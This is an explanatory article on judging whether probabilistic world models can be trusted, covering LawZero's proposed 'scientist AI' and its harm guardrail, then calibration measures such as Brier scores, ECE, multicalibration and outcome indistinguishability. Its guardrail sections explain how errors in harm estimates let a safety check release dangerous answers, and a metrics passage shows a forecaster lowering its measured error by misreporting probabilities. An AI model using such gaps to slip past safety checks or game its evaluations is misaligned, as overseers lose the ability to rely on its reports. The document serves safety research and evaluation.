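# Evaluating the calibration and trustworthiness of probabilistic world models

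## What is a probabilistic world model, and what would it mean to trust its probabilities?

A probabilistic world model is a computer system that uses a learned representation of how the world works to estimate the probability that a statement is true. For example, a user might enter "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and receive a number between 0 and 1. Weather centres have run such systems for decades, each for a narrow range of questions. Some AI safety researchers now want a system that can assign a probability to any factual statement a person can write down, including statements about the harm an action might do.

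The rain example comes from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which gives the probability of rain as 0.05. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, is trying to build such a system. A large language model, the sort of system behind chatbots, instead computes how likely one string of words is to follow another, so it can give a popular falsehood a high probability.

If it does rain that day, the 0.05 could still be right, since events with a probability of one in twenty sometimes happen. A single outcome is weak evidence about a single probability, so trust has to rest on calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen, or on grounds for thinking that the system reached its number in the right way. How much trust is enough depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can tolerate a forecast of 0.05 when the right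 probability was 0.10, but someone relying on the system to stop a dangerous action may not be able to tolerate that error. They may also be asking about events that have never happened, so there is no record of past frequencies to check against.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

These systems are meant to form their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of data. For example, a toy forecaster might have two theories of Montreal's winters. Rain falls on 5% of New Year's Days under the cold theory and 20% under the mild theory. Before looking at any records, the forecaster gives the cold theory a probability of 0.8 and the mild theory 0.2. These starting probabilities are the prior. The forecaster then sees one record, which shows that it rained last New Year's Day. The likelihood is the probability of that record under each theory. Bayes' rule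 multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the record | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (rain on 5% of New Year's Days) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Mild (rain on 20%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

To predict the next New Year's Day, the forecaster averages the theories' predictions: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125. Before the record came in, the same calculation gave 0.08.

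That 0.125 combines chance in the world with lack of knowledge. Even a forecaster who knew which theory was true would face a 5% or 20% chance of rain, and more records would not remove that uncertainty. The even split between the theories comes from lack of knowledge, and fifty years of records would usually show which theory is true. The prediction would then move close to 0.05 or 0.20, but not to 0 or 1.

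The mixture matters as soon as anyone uses the number more than once. With a known 12.5% chance each year, independent from year to year, the probability of rain on both of the next two New Year's Days is 0.0156. With the forecaster's even split, it is 0.0213, because the mild theory, if true, raises the chance of rain on both days. This matters more in practice when the event is a harm instead of rain, because a mistake about which theory holds repeats in every case to which the theory applies.

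Limited computation also creates uncertainty, even when nothing is random and no data is missing. The trillionth digit of pi is fixed, and we know how to calculate it, but a person without time to do so can only give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. Similarly, weighing two theories takes only two multiplications and a sum, but a system that weighs every theory anyone could write down would never finish the calculation.

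### The design of the scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal for such a system is the "scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain the world from observations and have no goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The paper proposed using it to speed up scientific research, help people build more capable AI safely, and check the actions that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) propose to take. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the mathematical version, defining each part and stating the assumptions on which the whole depends.

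Every training record must be marked as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something, with the place and date. For example, the claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared enters the data as something that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025. Whether the Earth does so remains a hidden (or latent) variable, a statement whose truth the system must infer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text declaring the Earth flat. A model trained to treat that text as fact would learn that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on marked data would learn mainly about the people who write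 such text.

Bayes' rule treats a factual observation as true, so a falsehood wrongly marked as a factual observation would distort the posterior itself, and more computation would not correct it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data-quality checks and greater caution where they might occur. They specify what the marking must achieve but do not give a finished procedure for it.

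The central component is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its training target is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is the set of n marked records. The toy forecaster had two theories; here the prior covers an endless supply of causal models, each a program that specifies how some facts depend on others, and the authors suggest favouring those with short descriptions. The training objective, a measure of error that training drives down, must reach zero only when Q agrees with P_n on every query. Perfect training would therefore give the posterior exactly. Real training can only approach it.

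A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the subject of the query. Q then assigns probabilities to those statements and to the answer given each of them, and the system takes the weighted average. For a query about rain, the Explainer might propose "Montreal's winters follow the mild theory". If Q gives that statement 0.5, and gives rain 0.20 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false, the average is again 0.125. The Explainer supplies no evidence. It is meant to direct limited computation to the explanations that matter, somewhat as a sketch of a proof can justify more confidence in a theorem than reading its statement alone. When a record says that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must include among its proposals the statement that the claim is true, so that Q is trained to judge whether claims are true as well as whether people make them.

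### The guardrail

The last part of the design is a guardrail that decides whether to release an answer. The designers first name a harmful event, H. For each candidate answer, Q estimates the probability of H twice, once assuming the system releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two estimates in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 10% to 18%. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of H by a set threshold α or more, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. The same comparison can vet an AI agent's proposed action against a conservative default.

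In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a series of steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of harm is 1% if the system stays silent, and that α is 1. If Q estimates a 30% probability of harm after release, the log-odds rise by about 3.7 and the guardrail blocks the answer. If Q estimates 1.5% instead, the rise is only 0.4 and the answer goes out. The answer also goes out if Q estimates 30% after release but overestimates the risk of silence at 25%, because the rise is then only 0.25. The toxin is the same in every case. The guardrail depends on Q's estimates of harm, so large enough errors in them make it fail, however carefully the designers chose H and α. Overestimating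 the rise is less dangerous, but a guardrail that blocks a great deal of harmless work gives its operators a reason to raise the threshold.

Accuracy on each answer would not quite be enough either, because many releases that each carry an acceptable risk could together carry an unacceptable one. Bengio and colleagues treat an acceptable total risk as a further condition, which whoever deploys the system has to check or assume.

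### Two gaps between an answer and the truth

An answer from the Predictor can be wrong for two reasons. Q may differ from P_n because computation is limited, and P_n may differ from P*, the true and unknown probabilities, because the data, the prior or the set of theories is poor. In the toy example, suppose the mild theory is true, so P* gives rain a probability of 0.20. The exact posterior after one record gives 0.125, and a system that cut its calculation short might return 0.10. More computing would close the gap between 0.10 and 0.125, but closing the rest of the gap to 0.20 would require better data or a better prior.

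In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that a scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. This argument is about Q and P_n. They add that more data, or more informative data, would still be valuable.

More data may not help if the theories are wrong. If the true rate of rain is 10%, which neither the cold nor the mild theory allows, nearly all the posterior weight will move to the cold theory as records accumulate. The forecast will then settle at 5%, half the true rate, while appearing confident. The 2026 paper excludes this case by requiring that at least one model in the set be correct. The authors defend this requirement on the grounds that language, mathematics and code can express any known scientific model. They also require that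 any mechanism governing a future event already govern something in the past. This may be a modest assumption for a new harm that involves familiar chemistry, but it is much stronger for a harm that depends on something with no counterpart in the records.

The difference between P_n and P* also limits what the paper's main safety theorem can guarantee. The theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, where a Predictor is dangerous if its guarded use raises the log-odds of harm too far according to the posterior P_n. If the data contain no sign of a real hazard, P_n may give that hazard a low probability, and a Predictor that matches P_n and lets the hazard through will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues write that whether P_n adequately recognises the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems".

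The paper's claims about accuracy concern the distance from Q to P_n and are "asymptotic in data and compute", meaning that they hold in the limit as both grow. The argument also assumes that training brings Q to P_n on the queries the system will receive in use. Corrections for finite data and compute are outside the paper's scope, so it gives no figure for how far off an actual Predictor would be.

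The paper also reports no experimental test of calibration. LawZero's announcement of it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents it as a mathematical framework, and the authors list empirical validation among the work still to do. LawZero appears to have published no such test since, so the case that the scientist AI would be well calibrated still rests on argument. The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Work on the system continues. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The closest thing to a test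 so far is from outside LawZero. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) checks whether seven existing language models, none with this training, give answers that agree with their own reasoning through hidden explanations.

Evaluators who gain access to such a system can check it in several ways. The most direct is to score its probabilities against outcomes. This measures the whole distance from Q to the world, but only for questions whose answers arrive in time. The score doesn't show which gap an error came from, and errors can cancel. If the hurried calculation above had returned 0.18, it would have beaten the exact posterior by luck. Simulation can separate the errors, because in an artificial world whose rules the evaluators wrote, they can sometimes compute the correct posterior and see how close the training method comes to it. Evaluators can also compare the system's answers with one another,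 which requires no outcomes, though answers can agree perfectly and still be false. Experiments test predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes, which records of an undisturbed world may not reveal. Evaluators can also borrow methods from weather, climate and epidemic modellers, who have long experience of forecasting conditions that nobody has yet observed.

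## How is calibration measured, and why is it not enough?

To define calibration exactly, write f for the forecast probability and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f = v) = v

for every value v that the forecaster uses. The condition concerns groups of forecasts, and any single forecast can be badly wrong without breaking it.

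Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and three people each give a probability of rain every day. A always says 50%. B says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. C says 100% when B says 90%, and 0% when B says 10%. To check their calibration, we group each person's days by forecast and count how often it rained in each group.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency |
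|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| B | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| C | 100% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| C | 0% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, so A has one point in the middle of it and B has two points near its ends. C's points lie below the diagonal at 100% and above it at 0%, the usual sign of overconfidence. Most real forecasters use many values, so evaluators group nearby forecasts into bins and plot each bin's average. They should also show how many forecasts each bin contains, because a frequency based on five forecasts is a poor estimate of the true rate.

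A and B are both calibrated, yet on the same morning A may give 50% and B 90%, so calibration doesn't determine the right probability for a given day. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a predictor that always gives the overall average is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always gives the true probability.

A predictor like A that gave every case the overall rate of harm as its probability would be calibrated but useless in the scientist AI's guardrail. Its estimates for releasing and withholding an answer would always be equal, so releasing an answer would never raise the log-odds of harm, and the guardrail would never block anything.

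### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on 90 days and by 0.9 on the other 10, and scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. C is exactly right on 90 days and completely wrong on the other 10, and scores 0.10.

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.33. C's score is infinite because C gave zero probability to ten things that happened, and even one would make the average infinite.

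Both scores are proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces p. The Brier penalty the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic penalty is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero also gives p = q, so the forecaster does best by announcing q under either penalty.

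Some natural-looking scores fail this test, such as the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under this score, a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely expects a penalty of 0.18 for saying 90% but only 0.10 for saying 100%. C would beat B on this score, and any forecaster trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

The Brier penalty for one forecast can't exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate a logarithmic average, which matters most when the probabilities are very small.

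### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. Let n_k of the N days have the forecast f_k, let o_k be the frequency of rain on those days, and let ō be the frequency of rain overall. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, in words, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. This follows from the algebra above. Within one group, the average squared error is (f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). Averaging the second part over all the groups gives ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the group frequencies, and that variance is the resolution.

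| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Despite its name, reliability measures error, so zero is the best score. Uncertainty depends only on the weather. B and C have the same resolution because they sort the days in the same way. Anyone who knew C's record could recover B's forecasts by reading C's 100% as 90% and its 0% as 10%. No similar correction would help A. Miscalibration is often easy to correct given enough past outcomes, but a forecaster with poor resolution usually needs to know more.

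The decomposition can locate a fault that a calibration check would miss. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extended it beyond yes-or-no events and applied it to average forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than forecasts for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration and traced the drop in accuracy to a loss of resolution.

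### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness depends only on the forecasts. C is sharper than B without being better informed. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between 90% and 10% would be exactly as sharp as B, and would have a Brier score of about 0.41. Sharpness is therefore useful only in forecasts that are also calibrated. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

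In each of 10,000 rounds of a simulation, a computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. The ideal forecaster knew μ and used it correctly. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. Two more forecasters, the "unfocused" one and "Hamill's" (after the meteorologist who devised it), knew μ but distorted their forecasts in ways that roughly cancelled out over many rounds. All four passed the standard calibration check.

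| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of those intervals | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

Coverage barely differs between the forecasters, while width and score both rank the ideal forecaster first. Mitchell and Wallis, in *Evaluating density forecasts* (2011), objected that the example was unrealistic for time-series forecasts. They built another example in which existing methods did distinguish the forecasters, and concluded that a separate sharpness criterion was unnecessary.

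In *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, Tsyplakov (2011) proved that the principle is correct among perfectly calibrated forecasts, where the ideal forecast is also the sharpest. He still preferred to compare forecasters by a proper score, because such a score already combines calibration and sharpness, and because perfect calibration is hard to achieve. Suppose D forecasts 88% and 12% where B forecasts 90% and 10%. Taken strictly, the principle would reject D for being slightly miscalibrated and keep A, although D's Brier score is 0.0904 and A's is 0.25. Pohle avoids this by asking forecasters to reduce miscalibration and increase resolution together, accepting some trade-off.

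For choosing between predictors, the critics seem to me to be right.

 A proper score ranks them directly, while the separate terms are more useful for finding out what a predictor gets wrong.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Bayesian forecasters must expect to be well calibrated, whether or not they are. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid considered someone who forecasts tomorrow's weather each day, sees what happens, and updates coherently. An evaluator builds a test set by deciding whether to include each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency will shrink to zero as the test set grows without limit.

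A coherent forecaster expects their errors to cancel in the long run because, by their own probabilities, each day's error averages zero given everything known beforehand. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. If the maximum falls above it on 80% of days for years, this is still an extraordinary run of luck by the forecaster's own probabilities. Correcting future forecasts in light of the bad record would be sensible, but Dawid showed that it would also be incoherent. He concluded that forecasters should hold their own probabilities tentatively, like a statistical system they would replace if it performed badly. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is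 coherent.

The theorem requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, found that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated if it knows all the earlier outcomes when it makes each forecast, but not always otherwise. For example, after one wet New Year's Day, the toy forecaster with two theories of Montreal's winters gives rain a probability of 12.5%. If it had to forecast the next hundred New Year's Days at once, it would give 12.5% for each, although it expects rain on about 5% or about 20% of them, depending on which theory is true. It therefore expects to be miscalibrated. A system that answers many questions about harm before anyone learns the outcomes also lacks feedback, so it may expect to be miscalibrated too.

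Dawid also showed that the forecasts do become calibrated if the truth is among the theories and the prior doesn't rule it out. This condition resembles the assumption behind the scientist AI. But good calibration doesn't show that the assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster wrongly believes that every day has the same independent chance of rain, and gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing r wet days in n days. If rain comes in long spells, the forecast will still settle at the overall frequency and look calibrated. An evaluator will find the mistake only by checking calibration within groups, such as days that follow a wet day.

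### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can even become calibrated without any theory of the weather, but this can fail if the forecaster's method involves no chance. An opponent who controls the rain, knows the method and sees all past forecasts could then work out today's forecast and make it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%, which would leave the forecasts miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) used a similar construction in reply to Dawid, in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and differs from it.

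In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can, given enough days, bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever outcomes the opponent chooses. The opponent may know the odds of each possible forecast, but not which one the forecaster will draw that day.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can be well calibrated whatever strategy the opponent uses. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could be well calibrated by announcing the known chance of rain each day, rounded to a fixed list of values. Every strategy therefore has a good reply. With a limited list of values and a limited number of days, this is a finite game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does as well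 against all of the opponent's strategies. Hart shows that N³ days are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of at most 0.1.

A forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as desired using only past forecasts and outcomes, and the resulting forecasts may be worthless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of weather that alternates between wet and dry. One forecaster correctly says 100%, 0%, 100%, 0%, and another says 50% every day. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score. They also show how to improve another person's calibration without losing that person's expertise. The simplest method replaces each forecast with how often the event has occurred so far on days with the same forecast, which would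 gradually turn C's 100% into about 90%.

Good calibration is therefore only weak evidence of knowledge, though bad calibration still indicates a fault. Foster and Vohra's method needs the outcome of each forecast before making the next, so a predictor that answers a fixed set of held-out questions all at once can't use it. But calibration on such a set can be achieved more easily. If evaluators include every statement and its negation, exactly half the statements are true, and a predictor that always returns 50% is perfectly calibrated. On other sets, the predictor only needs to know the overall share of true statements and return it every time. Evaluators can guard against this by checking whether a predictor beats a constant forecast under a proper scoring rule.

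### Expected calibration error and its replacements

Machine learning researchers usually summarise a reliability diagram by its expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, take the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of forecasts in its bin. The ECE is 0 for A and B, and 0.10 for C.

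ECE is biased upward in small samples. Chance pushes the observed frequencies away from the forecasts, and ECE averages the absolute values of these gaps, so they can't cancel. Suppose the true chance of rain is 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, and B forecasts exactly that. B's true calibration error is zero, but its measured ECE will average about 0.033 with 50 days in each bin and about 0.07 with ten. Wider bins reduce this bias but can hide real errors. Suppose a forecaster says 82% on some days and 98% on an equal number of others, and it rains on 90% of the days in each group. Both forecasts are wrong by 8 percentage points, but a bin that holds both groups shows no gap, because the average forecast is also 90%.

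Because of this bias, a forecaster can also score better by misreporting its probabilities. Over those 100 days, B could lower its expected measured ECE from 0.033 to about 0.024 by forecasting 50% every day. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) treats truthfulness as a further requirement for calibration measures, meaning that forecasting the true probabilities should give the lowest expected error.

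ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example that also fits the hundred days. Suppose E forecasts 49.9% on all the dry days and 50.1% on all the wet ones. Without binning, E's ECE is 0.499, even though moving each forecast by 0.1 percentage points would turn them into A's, which are perfectly calibrated. Ten equal-width bins have a boundary at 50%, so they also give 0.499, while fifteen put all of E's forecasts in the middle bin and give 0. The paper also cites two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

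They propose measuring the distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For E, it is at most 0.001. The exact distance can depend on which cases the forecasts describe, so evaluators who have only the forecasts and outcomes must approximate it. One approximation is the smooth calibration error,

max |E[w(f)(Y − f)]|,

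where E[·] is an average over cases and the maximum is over weightings w that stay between −1 and 1 and never change faster than the forecast does. Without that limit on the rate of change, the formula gives ECE, because w can then jump from −1 to 1 between 49.9% and 50.1%. With the limit, E's error falls to 0.0005, while C's is 0.05. The measure thus treats E as almost calibrated and still detects C's overconfidence.

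Gopalan and Hu explain that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can always distinguish a calibration distance of 0.1 from one of 0.02. The problem shrinks in a large test where every forecast concerns a separate event. Wang and Yang (2026) proved in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* that, for a million such forecasts, the average gap between the exact distance and the version that smooth error approximates is at most about 0.004. Their bound is too loose to be useful for a thousand forecasts.

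These flaws may matter less in ordinary use than the examples suggest. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous measure on existing image classifiers and found that they tracked each other closely. For evaluators who still want to use bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE, which gives an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

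### How many questions are needed

Calibration tests need many questions, whichever measure they use. Suppose only 90% of the statements to which a predictor assigns 95% probability are true. In a sample of 100 such statements, the share that are true will typically vary by about three percentage points either way, so a result of 93% would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 90% or 95%. To detect the error four times out of five, while wrongly flagging a calibrated predictor only one time in twenty, evaluators need about 185 independent statements that all received forecasts near 95%. If only one forecast in ten is near 95%, the whole test needs about 1,850 questions, and more if many of them depend on the same underlying fact.

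If a predictor gives harm a 5% chance when the right figure is 10%, the error adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score on those questions, so it can easily go unnoticed in an overall average. But on the log-odds scale that the guardrail uses, the error is 0.75. With a threshold of 1, an error that large could decide whether the system releases a dangerous answer.

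## Can a predictor be calibrated for every group and every decision?

Suppose a laboratory uses a predictor to estimate the probability that each of 1,000 chemical procedures will work. Half come from textbooks, and 80% of those work. The other half come from internet forums, and 20% of those work. A predictor that assigns 50% to every procedure is perfectly calibrated, since 500 of the 1,000 procedures work. But its estimates are 30 percentage points too low for textbook procedures and 30 points too high for forum ones.

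Checking calibration separately for each source would expose the fault. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) requires calibration on every group in a very large collection, including groups that overlap, and calls this multicalibration. The motivation was fairness. A lender's predictor might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is calibrated for the community as a whole, yet the lender turns away members whose records show that they would probably repay.

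### Multicalibration

Let C be the chosen class of groups and p*(x) the true probability for case x. A predictor f is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every forecast value v,

|E[p*(x) | x is in S and f(x) = v] − v| ≤ α,

with exceptions for at most a fraction α of each group. The rule that defines a group may use only information available before the outcome. Otherwise C could include "procedures that will turn out to work", and the predictor would have to give each of them about 100%.

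A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average forecast in each group be right. If every procedure in a group has a 50% chance of working, a predictor that gives half of them 100% and the other half 0% is right on average but badly miscalibrated.

### Finding and correcting a violated group

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by forecasting 50% for every case. It then takes the groups one at a time, splits each group's members by their current forecasts, and compares the forecasts in each part with how often the event happened there. Wherever the gap is too large, it shifts all the forecasts in that part by the gap. It repeats this until it finds no large gaps, ignoring any part too small to measure.

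Suppose the laboratory's procedures are also either short or long, with 250 in each combination, and C contains four groups: textbook, forum, short and long.

| Procedures | True rate | Starting forecast | After correcting by source | After correcting by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, short | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Textbook, long | 70% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Forum, short | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
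| Forum, long | 10% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Mean squared distance from the true rates | | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

After the corrections by source, short procedures with a forecast of 80% still work 90% of the time, so the algorithm raises their forecasts by 10 points. If C had contained only the textbook and forum groups, the algorithm would have stopped one column earlier and left every forecast 10 points off.

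Groups overlap, so correcting one can make another miscalibrated. The algorithm still stops eventually, because shifting a share s of the cases by an exactly measured gap d lowers the mean squared distance from the truth by s × d². Correcting the textbook procedures, for example, lowers it by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. The distance starts at 0.25 or less and can't go below zero. If every correction moves at least 1% of the cases by at least 10 points, each removes at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups C contains. Nobody can observe this distance directly, but the expected Brier score falls with it, here from 0.25 to 0.15, so the corrections improve accuracy as well as calibration.

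With real data, the algorithm must estimate the gaps from a sample. It also chooses which gaps to examine in light of earlier results from the same sample, so it could end up fitting accidents. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this by restricting what the algorithm learns from the data. If a forecast is close enough, it learns only that fact, and otherwise it receives a slightly noisy frequency. They prove that the number of cases needed is at most proportional to

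log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this bound, but halving α multiplies it by 45, and making the smallest group ten times rarer multiplies it by 32. Running time is a bigger obstacle to using many groups, because it grows in proportion to their number unless the class has a structure that allows a faster search.

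The tolerance α is measured in percentage points, which works poorly for rare harms because the scientist AI's guardrail uses log-odds. Even a tolerance of 0.02, or two percentage points, allows a forecast of 1% when the right figure is 3%. Tightening α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound on the amount of data needed by about 316,000.

### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approached the problem from the auditor's side. The auditor receives cases with outcomes, which are either real or simulated by tossing a coin weighted according to the predictor's forecast. The predictor passes if no test in a chosen class can tell which kind it has received. Formally, for every test A in the class,

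|P(A accepts the case with its real outcome) − P(A accepts the case with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

A test that accepts whenever a textbook procedure worked would accept 40% of the laboratory's real cases but only 25% of those simulated from the 50% predictor, so the predictor fails this test by 0.15.

The strength of an audit also depends on the auditor's access to the predictor. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access and, for each, bound the size a predictor needs to pass. In the table, which omits constant factors, s is the size of the tests and q is the number of queries a test may make to the predictor.

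| Level of access | What the tests can use | Predictor size that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases and outcomes | s/ε² |
| Sample | The forecast for each case as well | s/ε² |
| Oracle | The predictor's answers to any questions the auditor chooses | s multiplied by q to a power of order 1/ε² |
| Code | The predictor's program | Doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε |

Passing without access amounts to multiaccuracy, and passing with sample access amounts to multicalibration, on groups that correspond closely to the tests.

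Oracle access makes an audit much harder to pass because the auditor can use the predictor's answers to easy questions to check its answers to hard ones. Some problems break down into smaller versions of themselves. An auditor who can't solve a large problem can ask the predictor about its smaller versions, combine the answers and compare the result with the real outcome. A predictor that passes at every size must come close to solving the full problem. Dwork and colleagues proved, under a common assumption about how hard such problems are, that predictors only moderately larger than the tests can't always pass. They therefore argue that auditors of high-stakes predictors, such as those used in criminal justice, should be able to question the predictor as well as see its past forecasts.

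This is the closest formal version of a predictor being "as good as the truth for these purposes". If its forecasts replaced the true probabilities, no test in the class would detect the change. But the forecasts can still be wrong. For example, a predictor might give a 50% probability to each statement that a particular digit of pi is even, for digits too remote for any of the tests to compute. Each statement is certainly true or false, but the predictor will pass if the tests can't distinguish the digits from random ones. Someone with more computing power or better information than the tests could make better forecasts, which matters if that person is trying to misuse the predictor's answers.

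### What a decision-maker may rely on

Suppose the laboratory gains 2 units of value from a procedure that works, loses 3 from one that fails, and gains or loses nothing by skipping one. Running a procedure then has a positive expected value only if its chance of working is above 60%. If the predictor gives every procedure a 50% chance, the laboratory skips them all, and its expected and actual gains are both zero.

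Calibration guarantees that the laboratory can't do better by using the forecasts in some other way, and that its average loss will match what it expects. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls these guarantees "no regret" and "accurate loss estimation". The second is especially useful when outcomes arrive late or never. But the laboratory might still do better with a rule that uses other information. For example, running only the textbook procedures would have gained 1 per procedure run, or 0.5 per procedure considered.

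Zhao and colleagues studied predictors that choose among many possible answers, such as seven kinds of skin lesion. Full calibration would require checking every combination of probabilities the predictor might give, which can take an impractical amount of data. A doctor who only decides whether to treat needs much less than full calibration. Each loss function divides the possible forecasts into those that lead to treatment and those that don't, and the predictor's average error needs to be small only within each part. Decision calibration requires this for every loss function with a given number of actions. The correction algorithm finds the division with the largest errors, shifts the forecasts in each part, and repeats.

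Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy. In their example of a hospital deciding whether to treat, actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied before correction, and nearly matched them afterward. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions, the correction converged in about five steps, and accuracy rose by 0.40% on average. On ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, the benefits were smaller and the method was more prone to overfitting. They warn that the guarantee concerns averages, so a hospital can't promise any individual patient a low expected loss.

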